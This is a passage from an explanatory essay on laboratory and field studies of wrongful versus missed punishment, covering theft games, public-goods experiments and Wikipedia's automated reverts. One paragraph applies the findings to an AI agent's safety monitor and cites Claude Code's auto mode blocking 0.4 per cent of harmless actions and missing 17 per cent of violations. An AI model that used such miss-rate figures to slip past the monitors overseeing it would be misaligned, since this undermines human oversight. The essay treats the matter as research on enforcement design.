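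In the first study, 48 students chose under every condition in turn. When the program made no errors, a thief always paid back in fines exactly what he had stolen, and 29.2 per cent of the students stole anyway. That is a surprisingly high figure for an act that cost the victim 10 euros and gained the thief nothing. Each of the error conditions made theft worth 5 euros more than honesty on average, and theft rose steeply in all of them:

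- 81.3 per cent stole when half of all thieves escaped the fine;
- 86.5 per cent stole when half of all honest players had to pay it;
- 77.1 per cent stole when both error rates were 25 per cent.

The gap of five percentage points between wrongful and missed punishment was only weak evidence of a real difference. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore ran a second study, in which 144 new students each made a single choice in a single condition. Of the 36 students in each condition, 33 (91.7 per cent) stole under wrongful punishment and 27 (75.0 per cent) under missed punishment. Their test, which only checked for more stealing under wrongful punishment, gave a 3 per cent probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 6 per cent.

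#### Tracing the gap to the money at stake

Each student started with 10 euros, as in the earlier example of risk aversion. Stealing therefore protected students from ending up with nothing when wrongful punishment was possible, and gave them a chance to gain another 10 euros when missed punishment was possible.

Rizzolli and Stanca separated the kind of error from the money at stake by varying the starting sum. A student who started with 20 euros and faced wrongful punishment ended with either 10 or 20, as did one who started with 10 and faced missed punishment. A student who started with nothing and faced missed punishment ended with either nothing or 10.

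| Error, at 50 per cent | Starting money | Possible outcomes | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed punishment | 10 | 10 or 20 | 75.0% |
| Wrongful punishment | 20 | 10 or 20 | 77.8% |
| Wrongful punishment | 10 | 0 or 10 | 91.7% |
| Missed punishment | 0 | 0 or 10 | 94.4% |

Theft depended on the possible outcomes and hardly at all on the kind of error. Rizzolli and Stanca conclude that risk aversion explains the whole gap, and that loss aversion and a special dislike of wrongful punishment do not contribute to it.

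Risk aversion can only have affected stealing indirectly, though. Because the fine equals the stolen sum, a thief who pays it has as much money as an honest player who avoids a wrongful fine. Stealing can therefore never leave a student poorer than honesty would, and a selfish student should steal in every condition with errors, however cautious he is. Caution matters only for students who are reluctant to steal and weigh that reluctance against what they would gain. These students apparently found it easier to justify stealing to avoid ending up with nothing than stealing to add to money they already had.

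The case against loss aversion is also incomplete, because Rizzolli and Stanca assumed that students measure losses from the money they start with. Students may instead have expected to leave with about 10 euros, close to their average earnings, and felt anything less as a loss. They could end with nothing in both conditions where theft was highest and in neither of the others, so this kind of loss aversion would produce the same results. It may be the better explanation, since the declining value of each extra euro should hardly matter when only 10 euros are at stake.

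Rizzolli and Stanca also point out that nobody saw who paid a fine, so public shame had no role. They suspect that making fines public would reduce theft under missed punishment but not under wrongful punishment, because an honest person can be sure of avoiding shame only under missed punishment. But stealing raises the chance of a public fine by 50 percentage points in both cases, from zero to 50 per cent under missed punishment and from 50 to 100 per cent under wrongful punishment, so publicity should discourage theft equally in both.

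### Rewards withheld by mistake

Employers make comparable mistakes when they judge work they cannot observe directly. They may deny a bonus to someone who worked hard or pay one to someone who did not. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016), in *Loss averse agents and lenient supervisors in performance appraisal*, tested which mistake discourages effort more. They started from a common finding in studies of companies that supervisors tend to rate their staff too generously.

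Participants first did a task for a fixed payment per piece, then said whether they would accept each of three contracts. Under the fair contract, the reward always matched the work. Under the severe contract, people often missed a reward they had earned, and under the lenient one, they often got a reward they had not earned. The computer picked one contract at random, and those who had accepted it could do the task on its terms. Significantly fewer people accepted the severe contract than the lenient one.

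Ordinary risk aversion cannot easily explain this result. In Milan the thief's gain was money, which changed how much the fine hurt. Here the alternative to working is leisure, and a participant receives either the basic wage or the higher one whether he works or not, so the reward is worth the same to him in both cases. Effort raises the chance of getting it, again by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is now the chance that a hard worker goes unrewarded and *b* the chance that an idle one is rewarded.

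Marchegiani and colleagues explain the difference with a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people judge an outcome against what they expected. Someone who thought he might get a bonus is more disappointed to miss it than he would have been pleased to get it. He therefore dislikes uncertainty about the reward, and the kind of error determines whether working or not working is more uncertain. In an invented example, a severe contract rewards 60 per cent of those who work and 10 per cent of those who don't, while a lenient one rewards 90 and 40 per cent. Working raises the chance of a reward by 50 percentage points under both contracts.

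If a person gets the reward with probability *P*, the chance that he gets nothing and compares this with a case in which he got the reward is *P*(1 − *P*). The opposite, pleasant comparison is equally likely, but losses weigh more, so the net effect is unpleasant and grows with *P*(1 − *P*). Under the severe contract, this product is 0.24 for those who work and 0.09 for those who don't. Under the lenient contract, the figures are reversed. Working therefore makes the reward more uncertain than not working does under the severe contract, and less uncertain under the lenient one.

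The same reasoning applies to fines. If every violator is fined but compliers are often fined too, people who break the rule know they will be fined, while people who keep it don't know whether they will be. But the experiment tested rewards, and people may respond differently to losing money they already have. Participants also decided in advance whether to work under a contract, which differs from deciding how hard to work once under it.

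### A tedious task as punishment

Fines suit experiments because they are easy to set and compare, but many real penalties take time or freedom instead of money. Rizzolli and Tremewan's *Hard labor in the lab* compared fines with compulsory work in a 2015 experiment in Vienna.

The work was moving 96 sliders on a screen to the exact middle of their lines. All 146 participants did this dull task once for 5 euros, then stated how much they would pay to avoid doing it again, an average of 1.66 euros. For 70 participants, the penalty in the next stage was a fine equal to the amount they had stated, though they did not know how that amount had been set. For the other 76, it was moving another 96 sliders. The two penalties should therefore have been equally unpleasant.

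Each participant decided three times how much to take from someone else, up to 5 euros. There was no punishment the first time. The other two decisions were made under a severe and a lenient procedure, in an order that varied between participants. The severe procedure punished 90 per cent of those who stole and 50 per cent of those who did not. The lenient one punished 50 per cent of those who stole and 10 per cent of those who did not. The rates of wrongful and missed punishment were therefore 50 and 10 per cent under the severe procedure and the reverse under the lenient one, while stealing raised the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points under both.

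| Penalty | Stole with no punishment | Stole under the lenient procedure | Stole under the severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 65.7% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Slider task | 75.0% | 63.2% | 48.7% |

With fines, the procedure made almost no difference. With the slider task, significantly fewer people stole under the severe procedure, even though it punished half of the honest participants. Missed punishment was therefore the more harmful error in this part of the experiment, contrary to the findings in Milan.

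The evidence for the other half of the claim, that the task worked better than the fine, is weaker. By chance, the participants who faced the task were more willing to steal even before any punishment applied. After Rizzolli and Tremewan adjusted for this and for the size of each person's penalty, the difference between the task and the fine under the severe procedure was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

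Victims also did not lose much less, even though there were fewer thefts. Everyone who still stole under the severe procedure with the task took all or nearly all of the 5 euros. The penalty was the same for taking 1 euro as for taking 5, so anyone willing to risk it had no reason to take less. The average amount taken per participant was 2.43 euros, compared with 3.01 under the lenient procedure, and the evidence that the severe procedure reduced this amount was weak.

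#### What a severe procedure communicates

None of the fines was large enough to deter a selfish thief. The largest possible fine was 6.25 euros, and stealing raised the chance of paying it by 40 percentage points, so stealing cost 2.50 euros on average and gained 5 euros. Those who didn't steal must therefore have had some other reason, and about a third of the participants facing fines had not stolen even when there was no punishment.

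Rizzolli and Tremewan think the penalties worked by expressing disapproval. They argue that an authority willing to punish innocent people to catch nearly every thief must regard theft as very serious, and that a tedious task conveys blame better than a fine, which can look like a price. As evidence, they report that people who disliked risk were not less deterred by the severe procedure, though they should have been if they were only weighing gambles. They also report that larger penalties reduced theft, but that the effect of penalty size did not differ measurably between the four combinations of penalty and procedure. Both results are failures to find a difference in a fairly small sample, so other explanations remain possible.

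The results count against two alternative explanations. The first is that people understated how much they disliked the task, which would have made it a harsher penalty than the matching fine. In that case the task should also have deterred theft better than the fine under the lenient procedure, and it did not. The second is that participants looked only at what would happen if they stole, and found a 90 per cent chance of punishment more frightening than a 50 per cent chance. But those facing fines saw the same percentages and stole about as often under either procedure.

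The larger difficulty is that the idea of punishment as a message can explain opposite results. Rizzolli and Stanca used it to predict that wrongful punishment would be more harmful, since punishing an honest person contradicts the rule. Rizzolli and Tremewan used it to explain why a procedure with many wrongful punishments deterred more theft. Either may be right in a particular setting, but unless researchers separately measure what people think the punishment means, they cannot use the theory to predict which error will do more damage.

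### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Penalty or reward | Error that did more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Markussen and colleagues | Fine of up to 16 points | Neither, except wrongful punishment in one of four conditions |
| Rizzolli and Stanca | Fine of 10 euros | Wrongful punishment, but neither when the possible outcomes matched |
| Marchegiani and colleagues | Loss of an expected reward | Failing to reward those who worked |
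| Rizzolli and Tremewan | Fine of 1.72 euros on average | Neither |
| Rizzolli and Tremewan | Slider task | Missed punishment |

The size of the fine explains much of the disagreement among the three experiments with fines. In Milan a wrongful fine could take everything a student had, and students received no payment for attending. In Copenhagen the largest wrongful fine was 16 Danish kroner, or a little over 2 euros, and came out of earnings from several phases. In Vienna a typical fine was less than 2 euros, and participants went home with 6.25 to 25 euros. Wrongful punishment did more harm than missed punishment where it could leave people with nothing, and about as much where it took a small part of their earnings. The one difference between the two errors' effects in Copenhagen also appeared where wrongful fines were largest.

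This explanation doesn't depend on a special aversion to punishing the innocent, and it is consistent with the Milan result that the gap vanishes when the possible outcomes match. It suggests that assuming the two errors do equal harm is reasonable for small penalties but not for penalties that could ruin someone. But no experiment has varied the size of the fine widely enough to confirm this. The studies also differ in country, wording and type of game, any of which might affect the results.

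Whether each participant faced both errors or only one may also have affected the results. In Copenhagen each student decided under both errors, one immediately after the other, and could easily see that the incentive to give was the same. In Milan the gap was five points when the same students faced every condition and 17 points when each student faced only one. The samples are too small to be sure that these two gaps differ. If they do, comparing the errors makes people treat them more alike than they would in ordinary life, where they usually face a single system.

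Fines and tasks may differ because people see them differently, as Rizzolli and Tremewan believe, but that explanation is based on 76 participants at a single laboratory. The reward experiment depends on another mechanism, disappointed expectations, which should also operate when the stakes are small. It is therefore the strongest evidence that wrongful treatment can be more discouraging even when it doesn't threaten anyone with ruin. It is hard to say why the same disappointment did not produce a clear gap in Copenhagen. Perhaps players there were already uncertain about what the other four would give, so a possible fine added less to the uncertainty about their earnings.

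Some evidence suggests that the size of a penalty and the chance of escaping it do not offset each other exactly as the theory assumes. Markussen and colleagues cite an experiment on speeding by Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness, in which a large fine with a low chance of detection deterred people more than a smaller fine with a higher chance, although the average fine was the same. If that holds generally, an authority can make up for missed punishment with a smaller increase in the fine than Png's condition requires. The experiment did not include wrongful punishment, where a larger fine also does more harm to innocent people.

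### Low error rates and repeated choices

In Copenhagen the chance of error was 25 or 50 per cent, well above the 12.5 per cent at which the higher fine stops deterring a selfish player. In Milan the fine only just offset the gain from theft, so any error made stealing profitable. In Vienna the fines did not deter a selfish thief even without errors. All three experiments therefore measured how errors affect people who comply even though it costs them money. They provide little evidence about what happens when a penalty is large enough, even after allowing for errors, to make compliance the profitable choice.

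Enforcers that work tolerably well are probably in that second situation. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, whereas the lowest rate of wrongful punishment in the Vienna experiment, apart from when there was no punishment at all, was 10 per cent. Auto mode misses 17 per cent of violations, which is closer to what the experimenters tested. Applying the Copenhagen result to such a monitor means assuming that a percentage point has the same effect all the way from 25 per cent down to nearly zero. People who give small probabilities too much weight would react more strongly, and people who ignore rare events would not react at all.

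The experimenters in these three cities also told participants the odds of an error, and participants made most choices once, before anyone had experienced one. Copenhagen provides limited evidence on the effect of experience, because students there learned after phase 3 whether a mistake had affected them. Those who had paid a wrongful fine gave no less in phase 4 than the others. But they already knew how often the program erred, so they learned nothing new about the error rate from the fine. Someone who has to guess the error rate could reasonably take a single wrongful fine as a sign that honesty offers little protection.

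## Experiments in which people punish on unreliable information

A program that fines the wrong people a quarter of the time keeps doing so throughout the experiment, but people who know that many accusations are false may start to ignore them, which changes the rates of both wrongful and missed punishment.

Suppose reports falsely accuse a share *e* of compliers and falsely clear a share *h* of violators. The enforcer punishes only people whom a report accuses, and acts on each accusation with probability *p*. Then

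*a* = *pe* and *b* = 1 − *p*(1 − *h*), so *J* = *p*(1 − *e* − *h*).

If the reports err 10 per cent of the time in each direction and the enforcer always acts on them, *a* and *b* are both 10 per cent and *J* is 0.8. If the enforcer acts on only half the accusations, *a* falls to 5 per cent, but *b* rises to 55 per cent and *J* falls to 0.4. In this example, acting on fewer accusations spares some innocent people but also halves the incentive to comply.

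### A monitor who hesitates

In *Enforcement and Compliance in an Uncertain World*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2009) had a participant act as a monitor, who received reports on whether the other players had contributed to a public good and then decided whom to punish. Depending on the condition, the reports could wrongly show contributors as free riders or free riders as contributors. Few experiments with human punishers compare the two directions of error in this way.

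Markussen and colleagues write that contributions fell faster when the reports could falsely accuse contributors, because monitors then punished less. But once a monitor had made a mistake, wrongful and missed punishment had equal effects on what players did next.

The monitors' reluctance makes sense given how many accusations would be false. Suppose nine players in ten contribute, and reports identify every free rider but also show 10 per cent of contributors as free riders. Out of 1,000 decisions, the reports would contain 100 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so almost half of all accusations would be false. When reports can err only by clearing free riders, every accusation is true and a monitor can punish without doubt. Two sets of reports with the same error rate can therefore lead to very different amounts of punishment.

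This kind of doubt should ease as cooperation declines. If half the players free ride, only 9 per cent of the accusations in the example are false, so the monitor has good reason to start punishing again. But by then the group has lost much of its cooperation.

On this account, the two errors do unequal harm because of the person who imposes the penalties, not the people who face them. Markussen and colleagues' Copenhagen experiment could not have shown this effect, because a program imposed the fines. Hesitation also plays no part when a classifier blocks everything above its threshold, although the people who set the threshold may hesitate.

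### Peers who punish anyway

Grechenig and colleagues expected group members to punish less when they were unsure who deserved it. The 144 participants in Bonn who could punish one another played ten rounds in fixed groups. Depending on the group, all, nine-tenths or half of the reports they received about each other's contributions were correct. Each player received separate reports, so the same person could look generous to one member and selfish to another.

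The players punished more as the reports became less accurate. They punished on 12.8 per cent of the occasions when they could if the reports were accurate, and on 25.2 per cent if half the reports were wrong. They spent slightly less on each punishment, an average of 1.84 units instead of 2.20, but punishment still rose overall.

If nobody contributed or punished, each player earned 30 units a round. In a fully cooperative group without punishment, each earned 42. Every unit contributed added 0.6 units to the group's total earnings, while every unit spent on punishment destroyed four, one belonging to the punisher and three to the target. These values make it possible to split average earnings into what contributions added and what punishment cost:

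| Reports correct | Peer punishment | Average contribution | Gain from contributions | Cost of punishment | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | 16.8 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0 | 35.3 |

With half the reports wrong, groups earned significantly less when players had the option to punish than when they didn't. The extra contributions were worth about 1.5 units per player, but the punishment cost 5.5.

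One wrong report in ten barely affected contributions, but it reduced what players gained from cooperation in the later rounds. With accurate reports, players captured 42 per cent of the possible gain in the first five rounds and 69 per cent in the last five, because the benefits of early punishment took time to appear. With a tenth of the reports wrong, they captured 48 per cent and then 44 per cent. The difference in the last five rounds is only marginally significant, but ten rounds may be too few for the full difference to appear.

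Punishment could have increased even if players took their doubts about the reports into account, because noise created many apparent free riders. False reports showed random amounts, so they always made someone who had given everything look less generous. Suppose nine players in ten give all 20 units and the tenth gives nothing. If half the reports were wrong, about three-quarters of the reports below 10 units would be about players who gave everything, compared with about a third if a tenth were wrong. Once Grechenig and colleagues accounted for how far each report differed from the punisher's own contribution, noise no longer had a measurable effect on the total amount of punishment.

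Players also reacted less strongly to bad reports that they had reason to doubt. When half the reports were wrong, the link between a low reported contribution and punishment was only about a third as strong as when all were right. This weaker reaction was not enough to offset the number of false accusations.

This experiment cannot separate the two errors, because its noise both made contributors look selfish and made free riders look generous. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner came closer to separating them in a 2012 experiment. In their games, reports on players had a 10 per cent chance of showing a contributor as a free rider, but never showed a free rider as a contributor. These false reports sharply lowered the earnings of groups that could punish, even though the games lasted 50 rounds.

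False accusations are especially harmful in a cooperative group. If everyone contributes and reports are accurate, there is nobody to punish. With a 10 per cent chance of false accusation, one contributor in ten looks guilty in every round, so the group must either keep paying to punish contributors or stop punishing and let real free riders escape. But the experiment has no matching condition in which reports mistake free riders for contributors, so it cannot show that false accusations do more damage than false acquittals.

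### When the size of the penalty is uncertain

People may also know exactly who free rode but not how much a punishment will hurt. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) studied this uncertainty in an online experiment with 320 participants from 41 countries. Everyone saw the true contributions. In the control groups, each unit spent on punishment took three units from the person punished. In the other groups, it took a random amount that averaged three and could range from two to four, from one to five, or from zero to six.

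Average earnings per round were 10.1 units in the control groups and 5.6 in the groups with the widest range, or 45 per cent lower. The chance that a player punished at least one other member in a round rose from 35 to 53 per cent. Spending on antisocial punishment (punishing people who contributed more than the punisher) roughly doubled. Players also contributed less, and many settled on giving about half their endowment.

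Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unpredictable penalties weaken the link between what people do and what happens to them, and that people who receive a harsher penalty than they think fair may become angry and take it out on others. The experiment did not test these explanations. The effects on contributions and punishment grew as the range of penalties widened, but the share of players who gave at least 8 of their 10 units did not fall steadily. That share was 62 per cent in the control groups and 35, 43 and 31 per cent in the groups with the narrow, middle and wide ranges.

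Nobody received a false report about who had contributed, so the 45 per cent figure does not estimate the harm from either enforcement error. The control groups, in which punishment was perfectly predictable, also did poorly. Their players earned almost exactly 10 units a round, which is what each would have earned if everyone had kept the whole endowment and punished nobody. Even when it was predictable, punishment used up nearly all the gains from cooperation, and uncertainty made matters worse.

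### One punisher instead of many

If peers punish too much and in conflicting ways, a group could let only one person punish. That person would have no rival punishers to retaliate against and could not add a second penalty to somebody else's. But if that person is unwilling to punish, nobody else can.

*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared central and peer punishment in an experiment with 240 students in Bonn. Each group had four contributors and an authority, who shared in the public good but could not contribute to it. Only the authority could punish under central punishment, and only the contributors could under peer punishment. The overall cost of punishment was the same in both. The game lasted 30 rounds, and reports of contributions were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

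Fischer and colleagues found that centralizing punishment did not raise contributions at any level of report accuracy. When reports were always right, or right only half the time, groups with centralized punishment and groups with peer punishment did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or total earnings. When reports were right three-quarters of the time, groups with peer punishment punished much more in the first 15 rounds and contributed more in the last 15. These effects roughly cancelled out, and total earnings did not differ significantly. Less accurate reports led to lower contributions in the later rounds under both arrangements.

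Peers gave extra punishment to people whose reported contributions were above the group's average, both when the reports were always right and when they were right half the time. The authorities did not. But when reports were unreliable, the extra punishment from peers often fell on people who had not actually contributed more than average. Those who had were not punished measurably more for it, so they had little to gain from an authority that avoided this behaviour. The authorities also had a weakness, because their punishments followed the reports less closely as the reports became less accurate.

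Each condition had only eight groups, so central punishment may have had effects too small to detect. Random false reports led to both wrongful and missed punishment, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the harm.

### Requiring several punishers to agree

A group can also guard against false accusations by requiring more than one person to support each punishment. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) tested this idea with 252 participants in Utrecht. In each round, six players each chose whether to give 20 points to a common project or keep them. Each contribution returned 8 points to every player, including the giver, so a player always earned 12 more by keeping the points. Players could then give up 2 points to take 6 away from another player.

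In half the sessions, each observer had a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a contributor for a free rider or a free rider for a contributor. Observers made these mistakes independently, so two would seldom make the same one. Depending on the condition, a punishment took effect if at least one, two or three players wanted it.

The effect of these rules on the two errors is easy to calculate. Suppose three of the other five players try to punish everyone they see as a free rider:

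| Punishers needed | Chance that a contributor is punished | Chance that a free rider escapes | Contributor's average loss | Free rider's average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.8% | 0.8% | 3.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Two | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.3 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

Requiring three punishers almost eliminates wrongful punishment but lets nearly half the free riders escape. Requiring two is a compromise, and it is the only rule in this example under which free riding loses a player more than the 12 points it gains. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore predicted that requiring two would produce the most cooperation when the reports were unreliable.

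It did not. They compared behaviour under each rule with 15 earlier rounds in which nobody could punish:

| Punishers needed | Change in cooperation, accurate reports | Change in cooperation, unreliable reports | Change in earnings, accurate reports | Change in earnings, unreliable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +42 points | +30 points | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| Two | +71 points | −3 points | +12.6 | −2.6 |
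| Three | +77 points | +4 points | +16.9 | −1.3 |

Changes in cooperation are in percentage points, and changes in earnings are in game points per round. Requiring agreement worked very well when reports were accurate. When reports were unreliable, cooperation under the two agreement rules was no higher than without punishment, and players earned less under every rule.

The prediction failed because it assumed that people would be at least as willing to punish when the rule protected contributors from mistakes. Under the agreement rules, unreliable reports made players about 70 percentage points less likely to try to punish an apparent free rider. When one punisher was enough, unreliable reports had no measurable effect on willingness to punish.

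The cost of punishing cannot easily explain this, since an attempt that won too little support cost nothing and nobody else learned of it. Perhaps players saw that their attempts seldom succeeded and gave up. Free riding may then have spread until few contributors who wanted to punish it were left. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Also, only two sessions began with each rule under each kind of report, so one unusually uncooperative session could have changed the results considerably.

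In a 2015 working paper, by contrast, Ambrus and Greiner found that collective decisions about punishment raised cooperation whether or not the reports were accurate. Van Miltenburg and colleagues list several differences that might explain this. Ambrus and Greiner used smaller groups that stayed together, and only 10 per cent of the reports on contributors were wrong. All members also saw the same report, and free riders never passed as contributors. People can agree on a punishment more easily when they see the same evidence, and free riders are easier to punish when everyone recognizes them. But requiring agreement filters out mistakes only if observers make them independently, so it protects a contributor much less when everyone sees the same false accusation.

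Neither experiment varied one kind of false report while holding the other fixed. The voting rules changed the balance between wrongful and missed punishment, but in Utrecht they also changed how often people tried to punish, so the results do not show the effect of either error alone.

### How contributors react to undeserved punishment

Grechenig and colleagues found some evidence that punishing people who contribute discourages them from contributing. For each punishment point received, players who had given the average or more lowered their next contribution by about 0.5 units, while those who had given less than average raised theirs by about 0.7. Less accurate reports did not measurably change either reaction.

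The later experiments found less resentment. In the Utrecht experiment, undeserved punishment made people less likely to cooperate afterwards only when the reports were accurate. Fischer and colleagues found that above-average contributors usually gave less in the next round whether or not their peers had punished them. When a central authority did the punishing, the above-average contributors it punished reduced their contributions less than those it didn't punish, except when half the reports were wrong. Fischer and colleagues think contributors may have read an authority's punishment as a request to give even more.

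Unreliable reports may also make undeserved punishment easier to forgive, because the punisher may have made an honest mistake, whereas with accurate reports a contributor knows the punishment was deliberate. This would also fit the Copenhagen experiment, where students who had paid a wrongful fine gave no less afterwards than the others. But in the experiments with human punishers, punishment was not random, and unusually generous players tend to give less in the next round whether or not they are punished. The comparisons are therefore only a rough guide to the effect of punishment.

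If people mostly keep contributing after undeserved punishment, wrongful punishment probably does its damage by making contributing a less reliable way to avoid punishment and by destroying money. The first Bonn experiment shows that the monetary losses can be large even when punishment still raises contributions a little.

### Paying for accuracy and voting for it

Better information would reduce both wrongful and missed punishment, but someone has to pay for it. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* examines groups whose members can buy more accurate reports. Players who bought any extra accuracy almost always bought as much as they could, and those who bought none usually didn't punish.

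Under this division of labour, well-informed people do most of the punishing, which should limit wrongful punishment. Whether enough free riders face punishment depends on how many people buy the information. Each buyer pays for information that benefits the whole group, so members have a reason to leave the purchase to others, just as they have a reason not to contribute. If everyone can see who has bought information, potential free riders can also infer from a lack of buyers that they are likely to escape punishment.

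Groups can instead choose a punishment scheme with more accurate reports. Markussen, Putterman and Wang, in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let participants vote between peer punishment and a central scheme. In some conditions, 10 per cent of the reports under one or both schemes were wrong. The scheme with the more accurate reports always won by a wide margin, but inaccurate reports reduced support for peer punishment more than support for the central scheme.

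Earnings may explain the difference. The errors lowered average earnings by about 12 per cent under central punishment and by about 20 per cent under peer punishment, where people aimed less accurately and some seemed reluctant to punish at all. Fischer and colleagues found no comparable advantage for central punishment, but their central punisher was a participant with the same doubts as everyone else. The advantage may therefore come from a fixed scheme that applies penalties reliably, rather than just from having one punisher. Because the vote combined wrongful and missed punishment, we cannot tell which of them voters most wanted to avoid.

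### Larger penalties and more cautious judges

In the simplest theory, another remedy for unreliable evidence is to raise the fine. This works only if enforcers are as willing to impose a large fine as a small one. In an experiment by Eberhard Feess and colleagues, larger fines made participants who acted as judges convict less often. Ottone, Ponzano and Zarri likewise reported in 2025 that judges compensate for possible errors by being lenient.

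Such caution can cancel the effect of a larger fine. Suppose a person gains 10 by breaking a rule, and reports wrongly accuse 10 per cent of those who comply and miss 10 per cent of those who don't. If a judge acts on every accusation, a fine of 15 adds 12 to the expected cost of breaking the rule, which is enough to deter a self-interested person. If the authority doubles the fine to 30 and the judge then acts on only half the accusations, the added cost is still 12. Innocent people are fined half as often but pay twice as much each time. If the judge acted on fewer than half the accusations, the larger fine would deter less than the smaller one.

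Reducing the penalty instead of acquitting has a similar effect. When evidence is less reliable, a larger fine is needed to maintain deterrence, but a cautious judge wants to impose a smaller one. Grechenig and colleagues also argue against adjusting the penalty to the strength of the evidence, but for a different reason. They think punishment is an inefficient way to maintain cooperation beyond a certain level of noise, so they would have an authority impose the full penalty when the evidence is good enough and none when it isn't. Their results support restricting punishment when half the reports are wrong, since groups without punishment earned more. But their players could punish on any report, so the experiment does not test how strong the evidence should have to be.

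## Field evidence from automated moderation of people

On Wikipedia, Facebook and Reddit, people contribute to something that others share, and software helps to check what they post. Unlike players in a laboratory game, they can stop contributing if they dislike how they are treated. Researchers can see what the moderators did but seldom whether they were right, whereas a laboratory experimenter knows which players complied. The penalties are also milder than most laboratory fines, since a contributor loses an edit or a comment and may get a warning or a short suspension.

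### Well-meaning newcomers on Wikipedia

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the site's defences against vandalism had driven newcomers away. Editors reject a contribution by reverting the page to an earlier state. Bots revert the most obvious vandalism within seconds. Other tools, such as Huggle, show suspicious edits to a human, who approves or reverts each one with a click.

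Vandals tend to have their edits reverted and then leave, so a simple correlation between reverts and departures would be weak evidence that reverts drive good editors away. Halfaker and colleagues therefore sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they judged each person's first editing session without knowing its date, and classed newcomers as desirable if their edits were valuable or at least well meant. The share of newcomers who were desirable held roughly steady from 2006. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the proportion of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the proportion still editing two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

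Those first-session reverts cannot directly explain most of the fall. Even if no reverted newcomer had come back, the rise in reverts would have lowered retention only from 25.6 to about 22 per cent. Later reverts and deleted articles may explain some of the rest. Each of these percentages comes from only about 80 people.

Across all years, desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session had 39 per cent lower odds of staying, after adjustment for the year and several features of the session. When a bot or tool made the revert, the odds were a further 88 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent interval for that extra reduction runs from 3 to 99 per cent. Among 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, including vandals, the extra reduction was about half, and the estimate was much more precise.

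Some of this damage may come from newcomers getting no reply. When newcomers wrote on an article's discussion page after a revert, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. Huggle users replied 7 per cent of the time, and the major bots could not reply.

The study measures continued participation, not compliance, and it doesn't isolate wrongful punishment. Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most reverts of desirable newcomers came from misunderstandings about the site's norms. Someone who writes a slanted paragraph in good faith has still broken the neutrality rule, so reverting it is a correct punishment for an honest mistake. The evidence is therefore about enforcement that drives away desirable newcomers, and some unknown part of that enforcement was wrongful.

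### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

People whose contributions are rejected differ from other people in ways that researchers can't fully measure. A regression discontinuity design addresses this problem by comparing people just above and just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose software deletes every comment that scores 0.90 or more. Comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 are nearly the same and have similar authors on average, but the software deletes only those scoring 0.901. If the two groups of authors then behave differently, the deletion is the likely cause. Researchers fit a trend on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the trends at the threshold, so that they don't mistake a gradual relationship between scores and behaviour for an effect of enforcement.

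The design works only if people can't steer their scores to just below the threshold and nothing else changes at the threshold. It also measures the effect only for borderline comments, and an author may react quite differently to losing a plainly harmless one.

Sometimes crossing the threshold only makes enforcement more likely, because users report some low-scoring comments and other systems exempt some high-scoring ones. Researchers call this design fuzzy, and they divide the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of enforcement. In a hypothetical example, crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 10 to 60 per cent and lowers later violations by 0.06 per person. Crossing it leads to deletion for only half the commenters, so deletion lowers their violations by 0.12 each on average.

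TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A model scored each edit for the probability that it was damaging, and coloured flags marked edits above certain thresholds. Human editors then decided what to revert. A "maybe damaging" flag raised the chance of a revert from about 6 to 17 per cent, and a "likely damaging" flag raised it from about 25 to 47 per cent. The study tracked the people enforcing the rules, so it did not measure compliance or participation among those they reverted.

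The study includes a rough measure of wrongful punishment, the share of reverts that are controversial, meaning that a third editor later undoes them. For contributors without an account, a "likely damaging" flag reduced this share from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues take as evidence of a lower false-positive rate. But this is the share of punishments that were mistaken, which is different from *a*. The flag also raised the proportion of these contributors' edits that were reverted from 33.5 to 50.2 per cent, so controversial reverts rose from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits. If controversial reverts are a fair guide to wrongful punishment, the flag raised *a* by more than a third, even though a slightly smaller share of reverts was mistaken.

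Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has used a similar count to approximate the error rate of automated reverts, which it put at about 1 per cent for its Automoderator bot at one threshold. Such counts miss any mistake that nobody else notices, so they may omit a newcomer who leaves quietly after a wrongful revert.

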